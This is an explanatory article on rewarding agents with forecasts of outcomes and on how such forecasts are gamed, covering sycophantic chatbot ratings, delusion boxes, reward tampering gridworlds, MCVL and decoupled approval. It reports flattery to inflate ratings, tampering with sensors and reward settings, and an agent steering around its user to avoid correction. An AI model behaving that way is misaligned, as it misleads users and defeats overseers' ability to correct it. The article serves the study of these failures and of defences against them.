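# Rewarding agents on predicted outcomes, and how the predictors get gamed

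## Reward, forecasts and the ways each can be gamed

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training a computer system, called the agent, by rewarding what it does. At each step, the agent's environment is in some state, which is everything about the environment that affects what happens next. The agent picks an action, the state changes, and the agent receives a number called the reward. A policy is the agent's rule for picking an action in each state, and training adjusts the policy so that it collects more reward. Developers also train chatbots this way, often using people's ratings of the answers as the reward.

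Rewards that come later usually count for less. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much less, and the agent maximises

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where r₀ is the reward for the present action, r₁ the reward for the next one, and so on. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives a sense of scale. With γ at 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it takes 15 steps to reach and 0.84 if it takes 17, so the agent has a slight reason to hurry. With γ at 0 the agent is myopic, and only the immediate reward counts. In a corridor of three squares with a prize beyond the last one, a myopic agent has a reason to walk towards the prize only when it already stands on the last square. From the other two, every move is worth nothing to it.

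The obvious way to make such an agent useful in the long run is to base its immediate reward on long-term outcomes. Those outcomes haven't happened yet when the reward is given, so they have to be forecast. The forecaster can be a person, a learned model or a market.

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes the intended reward, which tracks the task the designers want done, from the observed reward, which the agent receives. Reward hacking exploits differences between the two. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) defines it as getting high reward in a way the designer would not want if they understood it. In Murphy's example, a football-playing agent earns a bonus for touching the ball and learns to touch it repeatedly instead of trying to win.

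Reward tampering is the narrower case in which the agent interferes with the code, sensors or judges that produce its reward. Everitt and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that finds a bug in its satellite receiver, uses it to appear to be at its destination, and stops driving. The footballer's case is not tampering, because the touches are real and the bonus is correct under its own rule.

More training alone does not close the gap, and often widens it. According to Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) in their survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, high scores and real quality usually go together early in training. Strong optimisation then pushes the policy towards outputs that were rare in the evaluator's training data, where superficial features such as length or a confident tone come to dominate the score.

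### An adviser rated too early

Suppose a shop's chatbot advises buyers, and each buyer rates the advice at the end of the chat. The buyer hasn't used the product yet, so the rating can only be a forecast of the advice's real worth to them. The rating and the real worth are measured on the same scale, where 0 is the worth of buying nothing, and the chatbot can choose between two styles.

| Advice | Real worth to the buyer | Buyer's forecast, given as the rating | Overrating |
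|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Flattering | −0.2 | 0.9 | 1.1 |

If the chatbot flatters in a share *p* of its chats, its average reward is 0.6 + 0.3*p* and its average worth to buyers is 0.6 − 0.8*p*. Training raises the reward, so it raises *p*, and anyone watching only the reward would see steady improvement while the worth to buyers fell. When three in four chats are flattering, the average reward is 0.825 and the average worth is zero, so buyers would do just as well on average to buy nothing. When all of them are flattering, the reward is 0.9 and the worth is −0.2.

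The harm comes from the order of the two forecasts. If buyers had put flattering advice at 0.5, they would still have overrated it by a large margin, 0.7, but honest advice would have earned more and training would have favoured it. Even a fairly accurate forecaster, however, can do harm if its errors reverse a ranking. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) bases its formal definition of model exploitation on this kind of reversal.

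The example simplifies a case from *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), in which a shopper likes optimistic advice at first and regrets the purchase later. *RLHS* traces the problem to the rater's prediction of the future. The AI's advice influences that prediction, so an agent rewarded based on the rating has a reason to inflate the prediction by making things up or leaving out the drawbacks.

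Something similar has happened in a real product. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, about a week after releasing it, because the model had become insincerely flattering and agreeable. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term user satisfaction much more weight. OpenAI's explanation fits the pattern, but it comes without measurements.

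A designer can sometimes wait until the buyer has used the product before rewarding the agent. But waiting is slow, and Liang and colleagues point to the practical and ethical difficulty of letting real people live through the consequences of bad advice to produce training data. Farquhar and colleagues worry that an agent that learns from what eventually happens can discover long strategies that no overseer understands, including some that merely make the results look good. (An overseer is the person or system that gives the agent its feedback.) Forecasts avoid the wait, and some kinds also avoid rewarding strategies that nobody understands, but they give the agent a forecaster to game.

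### Reading incentives off a diagram

A causal influence diagram is a drawing of a decision problem that helps locate such targets. Squares stand for the agent's decisions, diamonds for the quantities it maximises, and circles for everything else. Solid arrows run from causes to effects, and dotted arrows into a square mark what the agent knows when it decides. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) proved in *Agent Incentives* that an agent, however capable, can have an incentive to influence something as a means to reward only if a path of arrows leads from its decision through that thing to a diamond. A path doesn't guarantee an incentive, because the effect along an arrow may be zero. Even without an incentive, the agent may still change the thing as a side effect of pursuing something else.

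The chatbot's advice affects the buyer's expectations, which in turn affect the rating. The chatbot may therefore have an incentive to manipulate those expectations.

*Agent Incentives* describes a similar case, in which a recommender chooses posts for a user and is rewarded for clicks. The posts can change the user's opinions, which in turn affect the clicks, so the recommender may gain by changing those opinions. For example, it may gain by showing posts that stir strong emotions if an emotional user's clicks are easier to predict. The paper proposes instead rewarding the recommender for the clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user's preferences. Changes in the user's opinions then no longer affect the reward, so the recommender has no incentive to cause them. The posts still affect the reward through the predicted clicks, which is necessary for the recommender to offer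 posts the user likes.

This holds only if the model predicts what the user would have clicked before the recommender had any influence. A model that learns from people whom earlier posts have already swayed would bring that influence back in. Everitt and colleagues suggest training the model to predict how many clicks each post would get if it were offered on its own. Even then, the recommender gets extra reward for any post whose appeal the model overestimates. The diagram shows which things affect which but not how strongly, so it cannot show how large that problem is.

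### Three meanings of "rewarding predicted outcomes"

The phrase covers three arrangements, which differ in who makes the forecast and who judges it.

In the most mechanical of them, a model works out what state the world is in, or will be in after the action, and a fixed formula scores that state without a person judging the individual case. An early version is Bill Hibbard's 2012 proposal, which Everitt and colleagues analyse in their paper on tampering. It computes the reward from the agent's own beliefs about the world instead of from the raw camera image, so observations serve only to keep those beliefs accurate. In the shop, a world model (a learned model that predicts what state follows an action) would predict which television the buyer takes home, and a formula would compare its features and price with what the buyer needed.

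In Farquhar and colleagues' method, MONA, an overseer does the forecasting. MONA trains each action only on its own immediate reward. Part of that reward is approval, the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. In the shop, an experienced salesperson would read the advice and estimate how well it will serve the buyer. Farquhar and colleagues mention prediction markets and entire research projects as possible sources of approval, but the overseer should not use the action's actual outcome. A judgement like this, made before the outcome is known, is called foresight feedback.

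In *RLHS*, a world model simulates what the buyer does with the advice and how the purchase turns out, and a person or another AI model rates the advice after seeing the simulated result. Liang and colleagues call this hindsight, although the outcome is only simulated. The evaluator no longer has to predict the outcome, a step where flattery distorts their judgment. The designers can also keep the agent's sales talk out of the simulator's input, so that the agent gains nothing there by talking up the product.

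With the numbers above, each of the three methods makes the adviser honest if it scores flattering advice below 0.6. Whether it does depends on the world model and the formula in Hibbard's version, on the overseer's foresight in MONA, and on the quality of the simulation in *RLHS*.

### Four ways to game the forecast

Current agents take an interest in how they are graded. The evaluator METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) examined an attack by OpenAI agents on the AI platform Hugging Face. It found that the agents seemed to be trying to understand how their scorer worked more than to find the answers to their tasks.

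An agent can tamper with the evidence that the forecaster sees. Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with a grid world in which the agent pushes rocks and diamonds and earns reward for the diamonds that its camera shows in a goal area. One square of the grid adds a fake diamond to the camera's view. The agent scores highest by covering its whole view with fake diamonds and then walking to the goal. Covering the view also blinds the agent, which gives it some reason to hold back if it navigates by the same camera, but not if the reward function has a separate camera.

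Guarding the camera doesn't stop an agent from finding actions the forecaster overrates. In this case the evidence is genuine, but the forecaster is wrong about some actions, as every forecaster is. If a hundred pieces of advice are each worth 0.5, and the forecaster's estimates miss at random by up to 0.2 in either direction, the highest forecast will probably be near 0.7, and training that rewards the forecast will settle on that piece of advice. This requires only many options and a training process that keeps whatever scores best, so it can happen without any cunning on the agent's part. Flattering advice is partly this problem and partly one of doctored evidence, because the advice is both the action the buyer is rating and most of the buyer's evidence.

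An agent can also tamper with whatever judges its outcomes. In another version of the grid world, two settings determine whether rocks and diamonds count for or against the agent. They start out wrong, rewarding rocks, and the agent can correct them by visiting the user. It can also switch the settings itself by standing on them. An ordinary reward-maximising agent that plays optimally sets both to +1 and collects both rocks and diamonds. If the reward comes from a model that learns from human feedback, an agent could similarly tamper with the feedback, and if it comes from a person, the agent could try to change that person's standards. Wang and colleagues class manipulating judges as one of the more advanced forms of reward hacking, which appear as optimisation intensifies.

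In the remaining case, the forecaster games its own reward. Designers usually reward forecasters for accuracy with a proper scoring rule, which gives honest probability forecasts the best expected score. That guarantee no longer holds if the forecast affects the outcome, which is called performative prediction. Suppose a model forecasts that nobody will buy a certain television, and the shop responds by taking it off the shelves. The forecast comes true and scores perfectly, even if people would have bought the television. A forecaster that learns from such scores can learn to favour self-fulfilling forecasts, or outcomes that are easy to predict, over those that would serve the buyer. The recommender that provokes its users to make their clicks more predictable is a similar case, except that there the agent influences the outcome.

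## Scoring the state a model infers with a fixed reward function

If an agent's reward depends on what its camera shows, it can raise that reward by taping pictures of diamonds over the camera, without moving a diamond. This would not raise the reward if it depended on where the agent believed the diamonds to be, because the agent knows about the pictures. In several designs based on this idea, the agent uses its model of the world to predict the state an action will lead to, then scores that state with its current reward function instead of predicting the reward signal it will later receive.

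### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau (2011) described the general form of the camera trick in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*. They imagined a delusion box, a device that sits between an agent and the world and can alter everything the agent observes. Each of the agent's actions combines an ordinary action on the world with a program that the box runs on the observations that come back. At first the box passes observations through unchanged.

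A reward-seeking agent receives its reward as part of what it observes, so it can program the box to show the maximum reward, 1, at every step. Suppose it thinks the box exists with probability P, and expects an average reward of r̄ from honest work in a world that has one. Using the box is then worth at least P per step. Honest work is worth at most Pr̄ + (1 − P), which generously assumes a perfect reward in any world without a box. The box wins once

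P > 1 / (2 − r̄)

An agent that earns 0.5 by honest work will switch to the box by the time it is two-thirds sure that the box exists. One that earns 0.9 will switch by the time it is 91% sure. Exploration can bring P as close to 1 as needed, so earning more by honest work delays the switch but doesn't prevent it.

The problem also arises for agents that don't use rewards. An agent with a goal stated in terms of its observations can have the box display those observations, and an agent that tries to predict its observations can have the box make them predictable. Of the four kinds of agent that Ring and Orseau considered, only the one that seeks observations it could not have predicted avoids constant use of the box, because it has little to learn from a box running the agent's own program. Ring and Orseau argue for these claims but don't fully prove them.

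### Computing utility from a model

Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, traced the delusion to utility functions that depend only on observations. (A utility function gives a score to each possible course of events, and here plays the part of the reward function.) In his alternative, the agent first infers a model of the world from its whole history of actions and observations, favouring simple models that make that history probable. It then computes utility from the model. The model has hidden states that the agent cannot see directly, and many sequences of hidden states may fit the same observations. The utility of a history h is therefore an average:

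u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q) × U(h, z), summed over every possible z

Here q is the model, h is what the agent did and saw, and z is one possible sequence of hidden states. P(z | h, q) is the probability of z given h under the model, and U(h, z) is the score the designers' function gives to h and z together.

Suppose U is 1 if a diamond actually is in the goal area and 0 if it isn't, and the camera shows a diamond there. If the agent has left the camera alone, the model might assign a probability of 0.95 to a real diamond, giving a utility of 0.95. If the agent has just taped a picture over the lens, the model might assign a probability of only 0.05 given the same image, giving a utility of 0.05. A reward computed from the image would be 1 in both cases. The utilities differ because h includes the agent's actions.

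Hibbard worked through two small examples in which the agent also has a positive reason to leave its observations unaltered. In the simpler one, a hidden coin keeps its value for four steps and then gets a new random value. The agent scores 1 whenever its prediction for the next step is right. If it watches the coin, it knows the answer on three steps out of four and guesses on the other, for an average score of 0.875. If it lets the delusion box overwrite its observations, it has to guess on every step and averages 0.5.

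That reason depends on the world being unpredictable. In a deterministic world, an agent with an accurate model could stop observing without losing anything, though the box wouldn't benefit it either. Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the real universe is random enough that agents will always need new observations. He gives the two examples instead of a general proof that such agents never delude themselves.

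### Finding the designers' goal in a learned model

The function U has to refer to hidden states of a model the agent has yet to learn. Hibbard suggests writing the goal as a description, such as "1 when John Smith is healthy, and 0 otherwise", and having an algorithm find the parts of the learned model that match John Smith and his health. He assumes such an algorithm exists. He concedes that the description may match nothing in the model, in which case the agent fails or keeps searching. His examples avoid this difficulty because their models have only three hidden variables, and each description picks out exactly one of them.

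The main objection to this approach appeared in print at about the same time. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) considers an agent that knows classical physics and whose goal is to keep a region at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms. If the agent switches to a quantum model that has no clearly defined atoms, its goal no longer refers to anything.

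De Blanc's remedy is to translate each state of the new model into states of the old one, choosing the translation that lets each model best simulate the other. He tried it on an agent that wants to stand at the right-hand end of a four-position corridor and then discovers that the corridor has five positions. The best translation from ten runs matched the new ends to the old ends and split the new middle position almost evenly between the two old middle ones, so the agent's goal remained the right-hand end. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models.

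A model that predicts accurately may not represent the concepts its designers want to score. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots, on simulated planetary orbits. It predicted orbits well, even in solar systems it had not seen. They then trained it further on a small set of examples to output the gravitational force on a planet. The forces it output were poor, and they implied a nonsensical law of gravity that changed with the slice of data. A reward function written in terms of force would have had no stable quantity in that model to refer to. The experiment tested how a network trained only on orbits adapts to a new task, so it doesn't show what large models trained on varied data contain.

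On the other side, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) prove a mathematical result in *Natural Latents* about two agents whose models make the same predictions but may use different hidden variables. They show when a variable in the first model must be a function of the variables in the second, whatever the second model looks like. The variable has to account for all the dependence between separate parts of the observations, and each part alone has to be enough to work out its value. Their standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. It can be worked out from any chunk of the gas, and once it is known, one chunk gives no further information about another.

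De Blanc's temperature goal could therefore still apply after the change of physics, even though its definition refers to atoms that the new physics doesn't include. But Wentworth and Lorell note that variables of this kind don't always exist, and nobody has shown that "the buyer is well served" is one. Their theorem also proves only that a translation exists. Finding it inside a trained network requires reading the predictor's hidden knowledge, which is a separate hard problem.

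*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) starts from the same assumption. It defines an AI's care for someone by that person's actual state instead of by reports about it, and tests the definition in a small finite model against a falsified report and a hidden observation. It leaves open whether a large model forms the description of the person that the definition needs. For now, the approach is most convincing when designers can name the relevant quantity, such as a position, a count or a temperature, and least convincing for goals like good advice.

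### Keeping the present reward function

A well-defined goal alone may not stop an agent from rewriting its utility function so that delusion raises its utility. Hibbard proved that the agent won't do this if it discounts the future at a constant rate, changes itself only for a strict gain, and runs a program that nothing outside can read or alter. The agent judges any replacement by its current function, and pursuing a different goal cannot score higher by that function than continuing to pursue the present one.

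Everitt and colleagues call the corresponding design for reward-driven agents current reward function optimisation, and trace it to Jürgen Schmidhuber's work on programs that rewrite themselves. A standard agent adds up the rewards R(Sₜ; Θₜ), where Sₜ is the state at a later time t and Θₜ is whatever reward function is installed by then. An agent with this design, choosing at time k, instead adds up R(Sₜ; Θₖ), which scores every later state with the reward function installed at time k.

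This deals with only one of the two kinds of tampering that Everitt and colleagues distinguish. Reward-function tampering changes the rule that turns information into reward. Some versions of *Super Mario*, for example, have a bug that lets a player run arbitrary code by making certain moves, and a capable agent could use it to set its own score. Input tampering feeds false information to an unchanged rule, as the taped pictures do.

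The rocks-and-diamonds grid shows how agent designs differ on reward-function tampering. The designers want diamonds in the goal area and no rocks, but the reward settings start out wrong, and a visit to the user corrects them. Once a standard agent has switched both settings to +1, it earns 2 per step for having one rock and one diamond in the goal area, although the intended reward is 0.

An agent that optimises its current reward function may have a different one by its next action. Everitt and colleagues call this time-inconsistency (TI), and an agent can handle it in two ways. A TI-considering agent takes into account that its later actions will follow whatever function is installed by then. A TI-ignoring agent plans as if its current function will govern all its later actions.

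| Design | Behaviour in the grid | Incentive to influence the reward settings or the user's feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Sets both settings to +1, gathers rocks and diamonds | Can gain by changing the settings |
| TI-considering | Avoids the user and the settings, gathers rocks | Only to preserve the settings |
| TI-ignoring | Does not avoid the user, leaves the settings alone, gathers diamonds | None |
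| Direct learning: treats the intended reward as an unknown fact and the user's feedback as evidence | Goes to the user as soon as possible, then gathers diamonds | Only to make the feedback more informative |
| Counterfactual: uses the settings the user would have chosen if the agent had followed a fixed, safe policy | Gathers diamonds | Only to make the settings more informative about that case |

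The TI-considering agent never switches the settings, but it walks around the user to avoid being corrected, which Everitt and colleagues also count as tampering. Each rock it then delivers scores 1 for it and -1 for the designers. The agent's design protects the reward function from both accidents and correction. The TI-ignoring agent accepts correction but has no reason to seek it. It ends up gathering diamonds because it doesn't avoid the user, but if the user stood well off its route, it would keep gathering rocks.

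The two designs that learn from the user have a reason to seek correction, but they can seek it too aggressively. Everitt and colleagues mention an agent that forcibly interrogates the user to find out more. Direct learning also needs the designers to specify how feedback relates to the intended reward. If they specify this incorrectly, the agent may dismiss a genuine correction as uninformative. The counterfactual agent may ignore a correction that the user would not have made under the safe policy.

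Everitt and colleagues derive the last column from causal influence diagrams, which can rule out an incentive but can't prove that one exists. Even if a path of arrows runs through the settings, the agent may gain nothing by changing them, for instance because the installed function already gives every state the maximum reward. Proving that the incentive exists requires a worked example like the grid.

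The proofs that an incentive is absent also depend on the causal diagram being right to leave out certain arrows. For the TI-ignoring agent, they assume that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions, and that the reward for a state depends on that state alone. The first assumption fails if other people can inspect the reward function and react to it, and the agent might then change the function to persuade them that it will cooperate.

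None of the five designs stops an agent from taping pictures over its camera, since an intact reward function will still reward a false image. Everitt and colleagues' most practical answer to input tampering is a form of Hibbard's idea. They give the reward function the agent's belief state, the internal summary from which the agent predicts what it will observe next. This can work in their grid with fake diamonds, because the view starts out clear and the agent can clear it again (adding a fifth fake removes them all). Training a model to predict future images therefore encourages it to track where the real diamonds are.

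They require that the reward function interpret the belief states correctly, which brings back the problem of finding the goal in the model. One model might encode 90% confidence in a certain state as (0.9, 0.1), and its successor, after more training, might encode the same confidence as (0.1, 0.9). A fixed reward function would then encourage the opposite behaviour, although nothing in the world had changed. A TI-ignoring agent has no incentive to change the encoding, but ordinary retraining could change it.

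### Modification-Considering Value Learning

*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) turns the principle into a working training method, MCVL. Many learning algorithms store each experience as a record of the state, the action, the reward and the next state, and train on samples of these records. MCVL filters which experiences enter the store, using a learned reward model that predicts the reward for an action and a learned value function that estimates the total reward still to come. Both are first trained on a set of experiences that contains no hacks.

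When a new experience arrives, the method works as follows:

1. If the observed reward is close to what the reward model predicted, MCVL stores the experience without further checks.
2. Otherwise it makes two copies of the agent and trains both for the same number of updates, between 500 and 7,500 in the gridworlds. One copy trains on the existing store, the other on the store plus the new experience.
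3. It runs both resulting policies from the same starting states for n steps. It scores each run by adding up the discounted rewards that the present reward model predicts, plus the present value function's estimate of everything after step n.
4. It stores the experience if the copy trained with it scores at least as high as the copy trained without it. If not, it discards the experience and resets the environment.

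The second step needs its long forecast. Opryshko and colleagues also tried comparing the policy before and after a single update, but this did not reliably prevent hacking. By the time one update changed the behaviour, the value function and the reward model already favoured the hack.

If the score for each copy is within ε of the true return (the total discounted reward under the intended reward function), MCVL is guaranteed to reject every experience that would lower the true return by more than 2ε, and never to reject one that would raise it by more than 2ε. The margin is 2ε because the two scores can be wrong in opposite directions. For example, suppose the true return is 10 without the experience and 9 with it. If ε is 0.4, the score without it is at least 9.6 and the score with it is at most 9.4, so MCVL rejects the experience. If ε is 0.6, the scores could be 9.4 and 9.6, and MCVL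 might accept it.

The guarantee covers one comparison at a time, so small losses could in principle add up over many accepted experiences. It also doesn't limit the size of ε. In the gridworlds, which use a discount factor of 0.95 and 30-step runs, a reward model that is wrong by 0.1 at every step can shift a score by about 1.6, even though rewards range only from −1 to 1. Opryshko and colleagues expect much smaller errors in practice, because the same reward model and value function score both copies and many of their mistakes cancel.

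The experiments covered four gridworlds and three simulated robot-control tasks, with ten training runs each. The benchmark was an agent trained directly on the intended reward, which MCVL had no access to. Ordinary learners learned the hacks, while MCVL performed about as well as the benchmark in all seven tasks. A simpler method, which froze the reward model after the initial training and then accepted every experience, performed about as well as the benchmark in five.

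| Task | Available hack | Frozen reward model alone |
|---|---|---|
| Box Moving | A cell pays +5 but leads the agent to push the box the wrong way | Matches benchmark |
| Absent Supervisor | A forbidden shortcut costs nothing when the supervisor is away | Collapses |
| Tomato Watering | A bucket makes every square look like a watered tomato | Hacks |
| Rocks and Diamonds | A switch changes the reward for a rock from −1 to +10 | Matches benchmark |
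| Reacher, a robot arm | Holding the arm in one small region for 15 steps pays +50 | Matches benchmark |
| Ant, a legged robot | Hard footfalls at speed trigger a faulty sensor that adds reward | Matches benchmark |
| HalfCheetah, a running robot | Running fast with the front end low triggers a faulty sensor that adds reward | Matches benchmark |

The results in the last column support the general principle more than they support MCVL's specific method. In most of these tasks, scoring behaviour with a frozen reward model, learned before any hacking began, was enough. The forecasts were clearly worth the extra computation only in Absent Supervisor, where nine of the ten runs with the frozen model did worse than the benchmark's worst run. In one Ant run, though, the agent exploited errors in the frozen model until the predicted return was far above anything achievable, while the true performance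 collapsed. MCVL's checks made training on the robot tasks 1.8 to 4.2 times slower.

A more common defence penalises the agent for straying from a trusted policy. Opryshko and colleagues checked whether any penalty strength would rank the best honest policy above both the trusted policy and the hacking one. No penalty strength did so in any of the ten runs in Rocks and Diamonds.

MCVL depends heavily on its starting data. In Box Moving, 300 steps of initial training in a version of the task without the hack were enough for every run to avoid it, but with no initial training MCVL hacked like an ordinary learner. All the gridworlds needed a hack-free version for initial training. On the robot tasks, data from random movements was enough, because these movements hardly ever set off the hack. If the starting data already contain rewards for the wrong thing, MCVL will preserve that error too,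 much as the TI-considering agent preserves its preference for rocks.

Tomato Watering is the only one of the seven tasks in which the hack corrupts what the agent sees, which makes it the closest to the delusion box. MCVL avoided the bucket there only when the runs that score the two copies used a transition model (a model of how actions change the world) that tracked the true state of the tomatoes regardless of the bucket. Opryshko and colleagues supplied this model, whereas Hibbard's agent would have to learn it. They tested a learned transition model in Box Moving, where a small network trained on 50 episodes of random play worked as well as the true environment. But nothing in Box Moving falsifies the agent's observations, so these experiments did not test what Hibbard's proposal relies on, a learned model that stays accurate while the agent can deceive its own senses.

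## Decoupled approval: feedback on actions other than the one taken

A person can also do the forecasting. In 2014 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed approval-directed agents, which pick whichever action they expect their overseer to rate highest. As in MONA, this approval should already account for an action's long-term consequences, so the agent can choose each action without considering later approval.

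If the rating arrives after the action, however, the action can tamper with it, and training would then reinforce the tampering. The overseer could prevent this by rating every proposed action before the agent carries it out. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, consider this impractical because a person would have to keep pace with the agent. They propose that the agent independently draw two actions from its policy at each step. It carries out one and asks the overseer to rate the other, called the query. Training uses only the query's rating.

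An agent that tampers still inflates a rating, but the rating is for whichever action it happened to ask about. The agent is no more likely to ask about tampering when it tampers than at any other time, so the inflated ratings don't favor tampering over other actions.

### Feedback that the agent can corrupt

The idea of separating feedback from behaviour came from an impossibility result. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) imagine a household robot that finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and gives it the maximum reward. Even if the robot suspects a fault, it can't tell from its rewards whether the false reward is the one for standing in the shower or the one for baking cakes.

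They proved that if the true rewards and the corruption could take any form, no agent can do well in general. For every possible world, there is another in which each true reward r becomes 1 − r and the corruption changes so that the agent sees the same rewards. The agent therefore behaves the same way in both worlds, and the more true reward it earns in one, the less it earns in the other. Knowing that corruption is rare may not help enough. One of their examples has 100 states, of which at most two are corrupt, and an agent that reasons correctly about the possible corruption can still end up earning 0.01 per step when it could have earned 1.

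*Learning When to Trust in Contextual Social Bandits* (2026) uses a similar pair of worlds for an agent that learns from other people's feedback. Whatever the agent does, it gets the same feedback in both worlds, but the best actions differ. In the disputed situations, no algorithm can beat chance without audits, which supply separate evidence about the true reward.

Everitt and colleagues attribute much of the difficulty to the fact that an ordinary agent learns a state's reward only by being in that state. If the observed reward is too high, the agent has nothing to check it against. An agent that can also learn about the state from elsewhere, such as from stories or a person's careful evaluation, can compare the sources. If at most q states give false information about rewards, the agent can learn a state's true reward by majority vote when it can observe that reward from more than 2q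 states. A single state is enough if the designers know it to be safe.

The agent still has to use the extra information. *Easy to Catch a Liar, Hard to Clear an Honest One* (2026) gives language models a verified record for diagnosing a possibly corrupt reward channel. The models recognise a corrupt channel more easily than they clear an honest one. As in earlier experiments, they can also state the right reasoning and then greedily follow the reward anyway. Decoupled approval doesn't rely on the agent's diagnosis, because its training rule separates the action taken from the action that receives feedback.

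Uesato and colleagues apply the separation to actions instead of states, so that the overseer's effort goes into situations the agent actually meets. Their formal setting comes from Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *REALab*, who call it a corrupt feedback Markov decision process. One step of it runs as follows:

1. In state s, the agent takes an action a and sends the overseer a query k.
2. The overseer's honest score for the query is δ(s, k).
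3. The action moves the world to a new state s′.
4. The agent receives c(s′, k, δ(s, k)), where c is the corruption function.

The agent never sees the true reward, which serves only to evaluate it afterwards. Since unrestricted corruption makes learning impossible, Uesato and colleagues assume that

c(s′, k, δ(s, k)) = δ(s, k) + c(s′)

where c(s′) is a number that depends only on the new state. A button that adds ten points to every score fits this assumption. The agent's action can determine how large the bonus is, but the bonus is the same for every query.

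In ordinary approval training, the overseer gives feedback on the action the agent takes, so the agent receives δ(s, a) + c(s′). Its best policy is to choose actions that lead to large bonuses, and if the bonuses are much larger than the differences in approval, the overseer's approval has little effect on which actions it chooses.

### The algorithm and the proof

The main algorithm is a policy gradient method, which adjusts the policy's parameters θ so that well-scored actions become more probable. The policy π gives each action k a probability π(k | s) in state s. After setting the initial parameters, the algorithm repeats these steps:

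1. Observe the state s.
2. Draw an action a from the policy, and separately draw a query k from the same policy.
3. Carry out a, which leads to a new state s′, and receive the possibly corrupted score d for k.
4. Change θ by α × d × ∇ log π(k | s), where α is a small step size.

The symbol ∇ stands for the direction of change in θ that increases the quantity after it fastest. A positive score thus makes the query more probable in future, and a larger score increases its probability more. The action a does not appear in the update. Setting k equal to a in the second step turns the algorithm back into ordinary approval training.

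The proof compares the average update with the one that clean feedback would give. Writing E for an average over the random draws, the average update is proportional to

E[(δ(s, k) + c(s′)) ∇ log π(k | s)] = E[δ(s, k) ∇ log π(k | s)] + E[c(s′)] × E[∇ log π(k | s)]

The first term on the right is the update from clean feedback. The second is a product of two separate averages, which is legitimate because c(s′) depends on the action taken and the agent drew k independently of that action. The last average is zero:

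E[∇ log π(k | s)] = Σ π(k | s) ∇ log π(k | s) = Σ ∇π(k | s) = ∇1 = 0

The sums run over all possible queries, whose probabilities always add up to 1. Making one action more probable makes others less probable, so a bonus that raises every query's score equally has no effect on average.

The result holds however large the bonus is, and it doesn't require the overseer to recognise tampering. But it concerns the average direction of each update and doesn't ensure that a neural network will reach the best policy. Decoupled approval also gives the agent no reason to avoid tampering beyond the overseer's score for it, so if the overseer mistakes an act of tampering for good work, the agent will learn to do it.

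### An example with a ten-point bonus

Suppose, as in an example by Uesato and colleagues, that the overseer's approval is 1 for working and 0 for tampering, and that tampering adds 10 to whatever score comes back. In ordinary training, working scores 1 and tampering scores 10, so training favours tampering.

Now the agent draws its action and its query independently, each with even odds, so the four combinations are equally likely. In the last column, we assume instead that tampering raises only the scores of queries about tampering.

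| Action taken | Query | Score if the bonus applies to every query | Score if it applies only to queries about tampering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | Work | 1 | 1 |
| Tamper | Work | 11 | 1 |
| Work | Tamper | 0 | 0 |
| Tamper | Tamper | 10 | 10 |

With a bonus for every query, working averages 6 and tampering 5. Both averages are 5 points too high, so the difference between them is still the true difference in approval. If the agent tampered nine times in ten, the averages would be 10 and 9, and working would still score higher.

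A single update can be badly wrong. If the two actions are equally likely and we ignore the step size, each update shifts the log-odds of working by half the score. The shift is up after a query about working and down after a query about tampering. The four rows of the table give shifts of 0.5, 5.5, 0 and −5. Their average is 0.25, the same as with clean feedback, but the shifts vary so widely that an agent needs many samples before this small average outweighs the noise.

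With the selective bonus in the last column, working averages 1 and tampering averages 5, so training favours tampering. The proof fails because the bonus depends on the query, so the average of the product no longer equals the product of the averages. The bonus cancels only if its average is the same for every query. Queries about working get no bonus, while queries about tampering get 5, which outweighs the overseer's one-point preference for working.

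An agent that seldom tampers may still be safe. If it tampers in a share p of its steps, feedback on tampering averages 10p, which exceeds the average of 1 for working only when p is above 10%. At 5%, tampering averages 0.5, so training makes it rarer still. The threshold falls as the bonus grows, and a bonus of 100 would lower it to 1%. Uesato and colleagues suspect that a weaker guarantee along these lines is possible, but they leave it to future work.

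### The correction for Q-learning

Uesato and colleagues also adapted Q-learning, a method that estimates each action's score and usually picks the action with the highest estimate. Drawing the query separately is not enough here, even when the bonus applies to every query.

Suppose the estimates favour tampering, so the agent tampers nine times in ten and asks about tampering just as often. Scores then average 10 for working and 9 for tampering, but the estimate for working rises slowly because the agent seldom asks about it. When that estimate overtakes the one for tampering, the agent switches to working nine times in ten. Most of the bonuses stop, and the averages fall to 2 and 1. The estimate for working drops quickly because the agent keeps asking about it, while the estimate for tampering stays high and is soon the higher of the two again.

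The query does not affect the bonus, but the agent's changing policy affects both, which links them during training. The correction divides each update by the probability of the query. A query made one time in ten then moves its estimate nine times as far as one made nine times in ten, so both estimates move at the same average rate. Uesato and colleagues proved that, under the additive assumption, the differences between estimates then converge to the true differences in approval. The policy gradient version does not need this correction, because ∇ log π(k | s) equals ∇π(k | s) divided by π(k | s) and so already includes the division.

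Each method ran 100 times on the ten-point example, starting from random estimates. Corrected Q-learning favoured working on more than 80% of steps in 98 of its runs. This happened in 15 runs without the correction and in no runs without decoupling.

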